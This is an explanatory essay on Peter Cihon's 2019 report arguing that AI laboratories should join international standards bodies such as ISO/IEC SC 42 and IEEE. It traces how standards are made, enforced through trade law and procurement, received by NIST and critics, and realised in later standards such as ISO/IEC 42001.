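# Peter Cihon's case for international standards in AI governance

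## Standards bodies and their work on AI in early 2019

In April 2019 Peter Cihon, a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published the technical report *Standards for AI Governance*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, funded it. Cihon argued that international standards bodies could spread safe practices among AI developers around the world, because they already know how to bring experts to agreement and get their standards adopted. Two such bodies had begun to write AI standards, but the laboratories most worried about AI's risks were mostly not taking part. Cihon urged the laboratories to join.

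### What a standard is

A standard is an agreed, published specification for a product or a way of working. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Cihon concentrated on two sources of standards. One is the partnership between the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that writes information-technology standards. The other is the IEEE, a professional body for engineers whose Standards Association publishes the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi.

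A product standard specifies properties, measurements or tests of a thing. ISO 668 fixes the dimensions of shipping containers, for example, and IEEE 802.11 fixes how devices set up a Wi-Fi connection. Agreed vocabularies also fall under this heading. A process standard specifies how an organisation should do its work: ISO 9001 covers quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. A company can meet ISO 9001 and still sell a mediocre product, since the standard concerns the running of the company. In AI, a product standard might define a test of how well a model copes with corrupted inputs, while a process standard might require a laboratory to review the risks before it trains the model at all. (Cihon crossed this distinction with a second one, between standards that spread unaided and standards that somebody has to enforce.)

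Voluntary standards gain force when governments or customers require companies to follow them. As Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a standard's criteria can become binding when legislators cite it in a regulation. Government buyers can also require standards in their contracts. Cihon described how project managers at the US Department of Defense may cite a standard when they invite bids, write it into the contract and later judge the contractor's work against it. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. Following a standard can also help a firm defend itself in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) directs member countries to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards.

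ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, and Fort notes that most of them are behind a paywall. A law that cites one of these standards may therefore oblige people to follow a text they have to buy.

Certification is confirmation, usually by an independent auditor, that an organisation or product meets a standard. It gives customers and regulators something to rely on besides the company's word. It can be expensive. Cihon put the full cost of certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, at upwards of $100,000 per facility in some cases. Some firms instead certify themselves, accepting that a regulator may act against them later if they do not comply. Either way, the value of the claim depends on later checks, such as periodic audits, renewed applications, or an investigation after an accident or a whistleblower's complaint.

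### From proposal to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Standardization Administration of China. IEC's members are national committees. In 1987 the two organisations set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has published about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format. Countries belong to JTC 1's AI subcommittee, SC 42, either as participating members, which vote on its work, or as observers.

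Individual researchers must go through a national "mirror committee" to take part in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI. The mirror committee follows the subcommittee's work, and experts can use it to shape their country's position. In 2019, the American committee was open to any US national with a material stake in the work, for a fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. The British committee was BSI's ART/1. National bodies also appoint the experts who sit in SC 42's working groups and write the drafts.

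ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terminology, shows how this works. In January 2019 Wael William Diab (2019), SC 42's chair, listed it in his slides *Artificial Intelligence* as a first working draft, with a German editor and a Canadian leading the working group. It had passed the proposal stage and had several stages left. ISO/IEC (2023) set out the full process in the JTC 1 rulebook, and the voting thresholds below come from that edition.

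A project begins with a proposal, which a national body often submits with an outline or first draft. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of those voting, and at least five of the countries in favour must promise to supply experts (four in a small committee). A country that votes no must explain why, or its vote does not count.

The working group then writes drafts until its experts agree on one. According to ISO, they act independently and not as national delegates. The agreed draft goes to the member countries for comment, for eight weeks by default. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may circulate several revised drafts before its chair decides that the members have reached consensus.

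Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and it "need not imply unanimity". The committee's leaders have a good deal of discretion, because they decide whether an objection counts as sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but they do not have to succeed. An objector can appeal but has no veto.

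The formal votes are less flexible. After eight weeks for translation, all national bodies, including those outside the subcommittee, have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions are not counted. SC 42 had 22 participating members in January 2019. If all of them had voted yes or no, and no other country had voted, the limit on opposing votes would have been harder to meet, since six opponents could have stopped a draft that sixteen countries supported. A draft that passes but still needs technical changes usually goes to a final eight-week vote under the same two tests, after which nobody may change its technical content. The standard is then published, and it is reviewed within five years.

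The process is slow. Even with only one round of comments, the periods for voting, comment and translation add up to 48 weeks, not including drafting. ISO has since tightened the timetable. Under a single rulebook for ISO and IEC, in force since 5 October 2026, a project must reach approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year (ISO, 2026).

Any interested individual could join a working group in IEEE's 7000 series, on the ethics of autonomous systems, by contacting the group, without going through a national body. Cihon judged that governments had correspondingly less influence in IEEE than in ISO/IEC. Membership is open, but Fort observes that IEEE's participants are disproportionately based in the United States.

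### The AI projects under way in January 2019

SC 42 was barely a year old. JTC 1 resolved to create it at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and it first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, according to the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020). Countries had competed to run it. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, heard from people familiar with the process that the election of the secretariat, which guides a committee's daily work, was "hotly contested". ANSI won it. They described the choice of Beijing for the first meeting, and of Diab, a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei, as chair, as a consolation of sorts for China. (SC 42's own documents list Diab under the United States.)

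The subcommittee had ten projects, three of them on "big data" and mostly inherited from an earlier group. The terminology standard and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing systems that use machine learning, dealt with AI in general and were both at the first working draft. A working group on trustworthiness was preparing three technical reports, which inform readers without setting requirements. They covered bias in AI systems, trustworthiness in general, and ways of assessing the robustness of neural networks. A fourth technical report collected examples of AI in use. Diab also listed a draft on what the use of AI means for an organisation's governance, which Cihon's inventory leaves out, and an upcoming vote on whether to start work on risk management.

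None of this work gave developers guidance on how to build or test a system safely. Cihon called it "preliminary in nature" and thought researchers could help most with the neural-network report.

IEEE was further along. It had started its series in 2016 and had 14 projects by January 2019. The P in each project's number means the project is still in development.

| Project | Subject | Kind, as Cihon classified it |
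|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Addressing ethical concerns during system design | Process |
| P7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Product |
| P7002 | Data privacy | Process |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | Process |
| P7004 | Handling of children's and students' data | Process |
| P7005 | Handling of employees' data | Process |
| P7006 | Personal AI agents that individuals control | Product |
| P7007 | Shared concepts for the ethical design of robots | Product |
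| P7008 | Systems that nudge people's behaviour | Process |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | Product |
| P7010 | Measures of effects on human well-being | Product |
| P7011 | Rating the trustworthiness of news sources | Process |
| P7012 | Privacy terms that machines can read | Product |
| P7013 | Accuracy of automated facial analysis | Product |

Cihon singled out two IEEE standards projects as relevant to people concerned with more advanced AI. The P7001 group was trying to define measurable levels of transparency, which inspectors might one day use to monitor compliance with an agreement on AI development. The P7009 group planned procedures for measuring, testing and certifying whether a system fails safely, meaning that a breakdown does not leave it in a dangerous state. The groups had not yet settled the scope of either standard, which would determine how far it applied to research laboratories.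 IEEE had also begun a certification programme for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. Only people from organisations with advanced corporate membership could help develop it, and it was not yet clear whether outsiders would verify the certificates.

### Governments and laboratories

Both leading AI powers had declared an interest in AI standards. President Donald Trump's executive order of 11 February 2019 made American leadership on international technical standards for AI a priority. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to draft a plan identifying the standards bodies the government should engage. This went further than the Obama administration's 2016 research plan, which had named ten areas in need of standards, including safety, but had not specified that the work should be international. Not everyone in American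 industry saw a need for new rules, and Ding and colleagues quote a US Chamber of Commerce official who said that existing laws and regulators already covered AI well.

China had moved earlier, in January 2018, when a standards institute under its industry ministry published a white paper on AI standardisation, written with some 30 companies, universities and other organisations. The paper called for China to work with other countries on universal principles and standards for AI safety, and it listed 23 standards as urgently needed. Ding and colleagues found several motives. A company whose patents end up in a standard can collect royalties from everyone who follows it. Officials also hoped that tested products would prevent accidents and a public backlash, and they wanted a "right to speak" in international rule-making, having felt shut out when others set the rules of the internet. Ding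 and colleagues worried that the drafters came mostly from companies and included no major civil-society groups of the kind active in the American debate.

Cihon found that Western AI laboratories were mostly absent from standards bodies. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that mirrored SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Very few volunteers from such organisations had joined the IEEE groups, though Cihon based this on observing one working group and interviewing the chair of another. By contrast, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek had all sent people to SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing, as part of the Chinese delegation.

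Some of the absent organisations considered standards important, but saw them as work for later or for a less formal setting. The Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI companies, was working on best practices outside the standards bodies. OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing standards research in the future, when the company would publish less of its other work.

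## What Cihon argued in April 2019

Cihon's argument begins with competition between countries. Governments wanted to attract AI companies and speed up research, and they might not increase oversight to match. This could lead to a race to the bottom, in which each country keeps its rules light for fear of losing companies to countries with lighter ones. It could happen even if no company moved or threatened to. Cihon saw no effective global mechanism to stop it, and he thought the possible harms ranged from biased systems to threats to human survival. He wanted AI laboratories to join the standards committees early, before the committees' work became more political.

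Cihon conceded in a footnote that such races are rare in practice because governments and companies are slow to change course. He expected them to move faster on AI because the stakes are so high. This is a hunch, and high stakes could also push governments to regulate. But his remedy does not depend entirely on that hunch, since good safety practices are worth spreading even if no government is cutting its rules.

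### How standards would help

Cihon thought standards could spread good practice, build trust and make development more efficient. A standard might call for systems that resist attack, explain their decisions or fail safely. If enough developers adopted it, money might move away from opaque and insecure methods, which would also reduce the risk from later, more capable systems. A standard for research itself could make safety checks routine.

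Trust is harder to establish, because rival laboratories cannot publish everything. Openly describing a powerful system, or even accurately reporting what it can do, might be dangerous. OpenAI had just released only part of its language model GPT-2. Cihon proposed partial openness, an idea he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When a laboratory credibly commits to a known standard, outsiders learn something about how it operates without learning what it has built. Governments could build on such agreements later. To protect the ozone layer, for example, they first signed the Vienna Convention as a framework and then agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced.

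Standards bring the usual commercial efficiencies of fewer trade barriers, systems that work together, and less duplicated effort. One objection is that by making AI development cheaper and faster, standards may speed up the race that tempts developers to neglect safety. Cihon replied that enforced standards could also require safe practices, and that developers who trust each other have less reason to rush. He added that the standards committees would make development more efficient whether or not safety-minded researchers took part.

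That last point is his best, because it means staying away would not slow anything down. The rest of the reply is weaker. Developers will readily adopt standards that save them money but may need a push to adopt ones that make them more careful, so the efficiency gains could come well before the safety gains.

Cihon accepted that a new treaty body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, might suit AI well. He left its design aside because campaigners tend to get further by working through existing institutions, and a later agency could take over the standards already in place. Standards bodies also give experts unusual influence. A scientist on a drafting committee helps write the text and can continue doing research, while one who testifies to a legislature may have no effect on the law. In July 2019, in a post in the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series, he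 added that a standard normally takes no more than four years, whereas the data-privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took nearly 40 years to gain substantive force.

### Which standards need enforcing

Cihon sorted standards by what they govern (a product or a process) and by why anyone would follow them. A "network" standard benefits each party that follows it because others follow it too. For example, a phone that can call every other phone is more useful than one that can call only phones of the same model. An "enforced" standard limits harm to others, as a pollution standard does, but each party is tempted to ignore it unless somebody enforces it or rewards compliance.

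| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Information security management (ISO/IEC 27001) |
| **Enforced** | Sustainably sourced paper (Forest Stewardship Council) | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

He placed 17 AI projects in this grid, two from SC 42 and 15 from IEEE (including its certification programme), and classed 12 of them as network standards. Some of the sorting is debatable. For instance, he classed IEEE's project on algorithmic bias as a network standard, although a biased system often harms people who neither built nor bought it.

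An invented example shows why the enforced kind needs help. Two laboratories, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a safety process. Each adoption lowers the adopter's payoff by 3. It also raises both laboratories' payoffs by 2, because it makes a serious accident less likely and an accident anywhere would hurt the whole field. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
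|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not adopt** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 by not adopting. If B does not adopt, A gets −1 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. Either way, A does better by not adopting, and the same is true for B. So neither adopts and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the model Cihon used for pollution.

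Now suppose that adopters receive a certificate worth 1.5, perhaps because customers prefer certified suppliers. A laboratory then gets 0.5 rather than 0 by adopting alone, and 2.5 rather than 2 by adopting when its rival has, so both adopt. Any certificate worth more than 1, after the cost of obtaining it, has this effect. But an auditor has to refuse it to laboratories that have not done the work, or both could claim the reward without doing the work.

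The limit Cihon stressed is that basic research has no customer to reward the certificate. He argued that the further an activity is from an ordinary sale, the harder it is to get people to follow a standard for it without outside pressure. He found many precedents for standards on how companies develop products. For example, carmakers and the builders of nuclear control systems follow "functional safety" standards, which require them to assess a system's risks and reduce them to a tolerable level. He found no precedents for standards on how scientists do fundamental research, and he thought a safety standard for such research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

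### Trade law

The outside pressure could come from several places, and the most formal is trade law. Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires countries to base product rules on international standards, including ones that are nearly finished. A country does not have to regulate at all, but the duty covers old rules as well as new ones, so a new standard can expose an existing law to challenge.

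The first such dispute to reach a ruling was about sardines. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, describe how an EU regulation let sellers use the name "preserved sardines" only for a single European species. Peru, whose species the rule excluded, complained in 2001, citing a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-standards body, that covered 21 species. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the Codex standard was relevant because it dealt with the same products as the EU rule. A country might one day use an international AI standard to challenge a foreign AI law in the same way.

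Cihon saw three limits to this mechanism. The first is that few disputes have ended successfully. In a footnote, he reports some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes for 2015. But the summary of his source, the WTO brochure *Technical Barriers to Trade*, gives the 25,000 notices, the 470-odd concerns and the "handful" of disputes as totals for the past 20 years. So formal disputes are much rarer than his footnote suggests.

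Formal disputes could be rare because the rules are weak or because governments settle their differences earlier. The WTO favors the second explanation and credits its committee on technical barriers, where governments question each other's draft rules. Wijkström and McDaniels, who worked at the WTO, were more cautious. International standards had come up in 129 of the 364 concerns raised by late 2012. In most of the challenges they studied, the challenged government gave no clear reason for not using the standard. They valued the discussions but had no obvious answer to how well the committee settles concerns.

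The second limit is that the agreement covers products and the processes for making them, so nobody can use it to spread a standard for fundamental research. It also excludes services, and Cihon noted that scholars disagreed about whether digital goods with no physical form count as products. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, still listed AI's place in the agreement as an unresolved challenge. Even so, the EU notified its draft AI Act, a general law on AI, to the committee in 2021, and the members later discussed it as a trade concern, according to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024).

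Cihon's third limit is an exception that he says lets countries depart from international standards when they face urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security. He misdescribes the clause. Article 2.10 only lets a government skip the usual advance notice and consultation when it faces such a problem. The actual exception, in Article 2.4, is broader and lets a government set aside a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, even without an emergency.

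When the United States and the EU objected to a Chinese rule requiring phones to support a Chinese wireless standard as well as Wi-Fi, China replied that the international standard alone was not secure enough. A government that wanted its own AI safety rules could easily say the same of an international AI standard, so trade law puts less pressure on countries to adopt international standards than even Cihon's cautious account implies.

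### National law, buyers and insurers

National law can cover processes as well as products. Cihon lists Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea among the countries whose regulations refer to international standards. The TBT Agreement does not cover what governments buy for themselves, but EU law requires public buyers to draw on European or international standards where these exist. A separate, optional WTO agreement encourages the same. Some American and European towns and military bases have adopted ISO 14001 for their own operations.

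Multinational companies often find it cheaper to follow one strict country's rules everywhere than to run a different system in each market. They then have a reason to lobby other governments for the same rules, so that their competitors bear the same costs. Cihon's example is DuPont, which pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them. He thought AI might follow this pattern, since many of the leading research groups belonged to multinationals. However, the pattern depends on one large market regulating first. If none does, the same companies have no compliance costs they want competitors to share, and may well lobby against regulation.

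Cihon offers little evidence for the benefits he claims in lawsuits and insurance. He cites only a master's thesis on cybersecurity certification that he wrote with four others at Cambridge, and a legal scholar's proposal to reduce the liability of companies with certified AI systems.

### The evidence from earlier standards

Cihon's main evidence is the spread of two process standards. In 2017, ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 in 171. The spread of ISO 14001 is more impressive because companies took on considerable costs to reduce harm that falls largely on other people, and in return they gained a better reputation with environmental regulators. Even mid-ranking firms that did not market themselves as green adopted it.

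These numbers show that companies will pay for certificates, but not how much pollution fell as a result. Cihon admitted that ISO 14001 "has not solved larger environmental challenges" and told readers to expect similarly limited results in AI. The companies in both cases had customers and regulators to impress, so neither case is much evidence about basic research. He acknowledged that scholars had done little work on how standards spread in practice and asked for research comparing the mechanisms.

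### The comparison with 5G

Cihon expected governments to take a growing interest. Once one country tries to shape an international standard, the others have reason to do the same, or their companies may have to rebuild products to fit a rival's design. He contrasts the American machine-tool industry, which did not try to influence international standards and declined steeply, with its German and Italian competitors, which did and stayed strong. (Many other things affect an industry's fortunes, of course.)

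Cihon's fullest comparison is with 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Europe and the United States had used incompatible systems for the third generation, but by 2019 a single worldwide standard looked possible, which made patents in it more valuable. By one estimate, the American company Qualcomm held about 15 per cent of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, held about 10 per cent. The US committee that reviews foreign investment blocked a takeover of Qualcomm, fearing that it would give China a chance to expand its influence over the standard.

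Cihon forecast that AI standards would become more politicised in the same way. He did not think they had reached that point, since telecoms had been through four earlier generations of standards and had far larger markets depending on them. He thought politicisation could also benefit researchers by bringing more government support for their work on standards, but that ground rules would be easier to agree before the political pressure grew. In his July post for the United Nations University, he listed politicisation among the threats to the whole approach and mentioned the trade tensions around Huawei. He also conceded that malicious actors could ignore voluntary standards, and that businesses prioritise the standards they need for trade.

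### What he asked researchers to do

Cihon advised researchers to focus on SC 42 rather than IEEE, even though IEEE's projects were further along. He found governments that had written ISO standards into regulation, but none that had done so with IEEE standards. ISO also had experience with enforced standards, and he thought its closer ties to governments had made such standards more effective. Buyers and market pressure favoured neither body.

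IEEE was also at a disadvantage under trade law, because it had declared only in 2017 that it met the WTO's principles for international standards, and nobody had tested the claim. Wijkström and McDaniels describe a dispute over tuna labels in which the WTO's Appellate Body held that a "dolphin-safe" standard was not international, because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. A safety standard from a closed group of AI laboratories would probably not count as international for the same reason.

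Cihon made four recommendations:

- Leading laboratories should learn how standards bodies work, by hiring or training people or through outside partners. They already had the technical skill and the money.
- Researchers should join the existing projects. International associations such as the Partnership on AI could become "liaisons" to SC 42, which cannot vote but can propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts.
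- Researchers should work out what AI standards ought to contain and how to get each one adopted, starting with the companies or countries most likely to go first.
- Laboratories should use standards to build a culture of safety. A software package might, for example, ask a researcher to record the risks before it allows a model to be trained.

Laboratories could write a specification themselves before taking it to a committee. The programming language C began at Bell Laboratories and the PDF document format at Adobe, and both became ISO standards. An organisation can also apply to JTC 1, the joint committee above SC 42, for the right to submit its specifications directly to a vote of the national bodies, which had approved more than 100 standards this way. These are encouraging precedents for the procedure, but people adopted C and PDF because they were useful. A safety rule that imposes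 costs would still need enforcement after ISO had published it.

Cihon sketched two standards he thought worth developing. One is a safety process for research. The simplest version would be a checklist that researchers complete before starting a project, recording exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check its behaviour. Later standards could define levels of risk, set out precautions for each and provide for outside certification. For the riskiest projects, inspectors might monitor the use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. This is an enforced process standard for basic research, the kind he considered hardest to bring about. He suggested early trials might go better outside SC 42.

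The other standard is a common measure of what AI systems can do. Regulators could use it to judge how dangerous a system was, and countries could use it in agreements on AI, much as ISO's methods for measuring greenhouse-gas emissions support the Paris climate agreement. It should be easier to spread, since Cihon classed similar measurement projects as network standards, but it is harder to write. Researchers had tests for particular skills, such as ImageNet for recognising images and GLUE for understanding language, but no agreed way to combine such tests into an overall measure. Cihon accepted that the standard would have to wait until the science had advanced.

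## The report's reception and the first AI standards, 2019 to 2023

Cihon's report drew a modest response, mostly from people who already worried about advanced AI. The most detailed response came from Rohin Shah, who made the report a highlight of his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend.

Shah guessed that the most influential standards would be network standards like TensorFlow, Google's software library for building AI systems. Because these standards are useful when everyone uses the same one, he doubted that they could also change a culture in ways unrelated to efficiency. This challenges Cihon's hope that standards would make researchers more careful. Cihon had a partial answer, since a popular tool can also encourage safety habits, like his imagined software that prompts users about risks before it trains a model. But researchers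 in a hurry can enter anything, and users of open-source software can remove the prompt.

Cihon persuaded Shah that enforced standards matter, because organisations will often comply to earn a certificate that consumers trust. Shah's larger doubt was about alignment. He could see how standards might help with self-driving cars, but if humanity has only one chance to align a superintelligent system, it seemed very hard to write clear rules that would guarantee success without any testing. He raised the same doubt about a proposal by Jack Clark and a co-author for private regulators that would compete for companies' business under government supervision. He leaned towards a more hopeful scenario, in which developers gain plenty of experience without catastrophe and improve the rules as they go.

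In a later comment, Shah compared crash tests, which give direct evidence that a car is safe, with a requirement that experts spend five person-years analysing each design, which shows only that somebody has thought about safety. He thought rules like the crash test would be particularly hard to write for a one-shot problem, while rules requiring analysis could work in any scenario. Cihon's proposed checklist for researchers requires analysis, so Shah's objection doesn't apply to it, but a completed checklist is weak evidence that a system is safe. Cihon had admitted that such procedures were not foolproof but called them better than ignoring safety.

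Another early reader asked for past cases in which technical standards had prevented harm cheaply and been widely followed. Someone who had worked on energy-efficiency standards offered them as an example, and said that those from the American Energy Star programme had often spread to other countries. This supports Cihon's view that one country's rules can spread abroad. However, an efficient fridge saves its owner money, unlike a safety review of a research project. Cihon's own main example, ISO 14001, does not answer the reader's question either.

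Specialists in standards later cited the report briefly. Fort cited its observation that existing AI standards mostly served market efficiency and ethics. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, cited it on how standards can help govern AI, then used 50 interviews with standards experts to show where standards fall short.

### NIST's plan for the US government

The president had told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan the government's role in AI standards, and on 1 May 2019 NIST asked the public for information. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley listed Cihon's report among its recommended sources. In June the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) sent a joint submission with researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The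 submission named Cihon as the first contact and cited his report twice.

In the submission, the organisations repeated Cihon's argument that the market would not produce enough safety standards for fundamental research, and asked the government to fill the gap. They proposed five ideas for standards, including his checklist and a scale for explainability. The scale would consider who can understand an explanation and whether it describes what the algorithm did or only rationalises the result afterwards. The organisations also wanted NIST to prioritise international standards over national ones and to signal that future government contracts would require AI standards. They suggested that the United States consider bringing WTO disputes against countries that broke the trade rules on standards.

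NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI*, the final plan of 9 August 2019, recommended deeper and longer-term government involvement, especially at the early stage when committees settle a standard's scope and leadership. This matched Cihon's advice to join early. But NIST deliberately did not single out a standards body, whereas Cihon had favoured SC 42, and it told agencies to be flexible about which standards they used in contracts. It also warned that premature standards can misrepresent a technology and impede innovation, and judged that work on AI safety standards was still at a formative stage.

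The Oxford group's influence is easiest to see in the final plan's wording. In July 2019, the same organisations proposed ten changes to the draft that NIST had released on 2 July. Two of them appear word for word in the final plan but not in the draft. One is a new point of consensus, that standards should help AI systems "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". The other adds security to a list of things that AI testing should cover.

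NIST partly accepted two more proposals. The organisations had asked it to delete a sentence that left system owners to decide which risks to accept. NIST kept the sentence but added that owners must decide "within existing regulations and policies". The organisations had also asked NIST to add fairness and accountability to a list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it added only accountability. NIST rejected their request to remove a sentence tying the role of ethics in standards to the degree of risk.

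NIST did not say where the new wording came from, but the exact matches make the July comments the likely source. Others outside Oxford shared the underlying ideas. Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Its Plan to Develop AI Standards* reports that more than 40 organisations commented on the draft, and the July comments noted that the life-cycle language echoed the OECD's principles and several other submissions. The main text of the plan does not cite Cihon's report. The July comments probably supplied a sentence and a word, but there is little sign that they changed the plan's direction.

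### Cihon's later papers

In 2020 Cihon returned to the question of a new international agency, which he had set aside in the report. With Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, he wrote *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which draws lessons from the history of other international regimes. They argued that a central institution could be more efficient, carry more political weight and stop countries from choosing whichever forum suited them best. They also warned that it could be slow and brittle, and that strict rules might keep countries from joining.

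They concluded that a well-designed institution covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They expected fragmentation to persist for now and wanted researchers to monitor whether the scattered institutions were coordinating themselves. Cihon's 2019 report had treated existing standards bodies as a practical starting point. The later paper adds another reason to start there, which is that nobody has to commit to one design early, but it also implies that someone has to check whether the separate efforts work together.

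*AI Certification* (2021), which Cihon wrote with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum, is closer to the original argument. A developer knows more about its system than customers or regulators do, and a certificate can narrow that gap. The paper describes two ways certification can fail. A company may display the certificate without changing what it does, or faithfully follow rules that do not achieve their purpose. Better auditing can catch the first problem, but fixing ineffective rules requires evidence about their results.

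Cihon and his co-authors reviewed existing AI certification programmes and proposals, and found schemes for systems, individuals and organisations but none for management processes. The gap was striking because the 2019 report had drawn its main evidence from management standards. They recommended building certificates around criteria that would stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical criteria as AI changed.

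### What became of the projects

The June 2019 submission to NIST listed expected publication dates for the main SC 42 projects. All five documents below came out three to 19 months late.

| Document | Expected in June 2019 | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of trustworthiness (TR 24028) | August 2019 | May 2020 |
| Robustness of neural networks, part 1 (TR 24029-1) | August 2019 | March 2021 |
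| Bias in AI systems (TR 24027) | January 2021 | November 2021 |
| Framework for machine-learning systems (ISO/IEC 23053) | March 2022 | June 2022 |
| Concepts and terminology (ISO/IEC 22989) | March 2021 | July 2022 |

The terminology standard improved a good deal before publication. NIST's plan quotes the standard's third working draft, which defined an AI system as a "technical system that uses artificial intelligence to solve problems". The published version defines it as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine-learning system and the steps from collecting data to operating the finished model. These documents give engineers and regulators a common language, but a developer could follow both and still build a dangerous system.

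Of the three technical reports, the overview of trustworthiness surveys threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them, but does not cover levels of trustworthiness. The report on bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and, as Roberts and Ziosi note, does not deal directly with fairness. The neural-network report, which Cihon had most wanted researchers to help with, reviews statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness. SC 42 followed it in 2023 with a standard on using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a network keeps a given property. This work was useful progress, but it concerns individual networks rather than the conduct of the laboratories that build them.

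IEEE finished its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, in December 2021. It defines transparency levels from zero to five for each of several groups, including users, the general public, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level one requires accessible documentation. Higher levels require the system to explain what it has just done and, higher still, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. This is largely the kind of measurable scale Cihon had hoped for. But IEEE designed it for people who use, certify or investigate a system, and an inspector checking a country's compliance with an agreement on AI development would need more than it provides.

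IEEE authorised work on its fail-safe standard, IEEE 7009, in July 2017 and finished it in 2024, about seven years later. Cihon had written in 2019 that a standard normally takes no more than four years. ChatGPT was released and spread around the world before the standard was ready.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which filled the gap that the 2021 paper had identified. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. It is a process standard with the same basic structure as the standards for information security and environmental management, and any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it.

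Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. To meet the standard, it would work through roughly these steps:

1. It defines the scope of the management system, meaning the products and activities covered.
2. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities.
3. It decides which risks it is willing to accept, assesses the risks of its AI work and chooses how to treat them.
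4. It separately assesses the possible effects on individuals, groups and society. Here that would include applicants whom the software wrongly ranks low.
5. It compares its safeguards with a list of 38 controls in an annex, on subjects such as data quality, documentation, event logs and suppliers. It may leave a control out, but it has to justify the omission in writing.
6. It trains staff, keeps records, monitors the results and audits itself. Managers review the system regularly and correct what has gone wrong.

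The company hires an independent certification body, normally one accredited by a national authority, because ISO does not issue certificates itself. The auditors first read the company's documents and check that it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The company has to correct any serious failure they find before it gets the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a full reassessment at the end. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the competence auditors need to assess AI management systems.

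A certificate shows that an organisation has a working procedure for managing AI risks. It does not show that a particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no pass mark for a model and no list of dangerous capabilities to test for. Two companies with identical models could set very different limits on acceptable risk, and both could pass. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products, so a buyer has to read the scope. (European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, EN 18286, to support the EU's AI law.)

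This is the kind of evidence that Shah compared to five person-years of safety analysis. A competent audit should catch a company that displays a certificate and changes nothing. It cannot establish whether the procedures reduce harm, and procedures that don't were the other failure Cihon and his co-authors described in 2021. The standard could still do some good, because a laboratory will find it harder to ignore its risks if it has to write them down, name someone responsible for them and show the records to an outsider. But the laboratory chooses the scope, and the standard does not require it to include its most advanced research.

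### Who has adopted it

Several large AI companies have obtained certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, and Microsoft followed that year with one for its 365 Copilot assistant.

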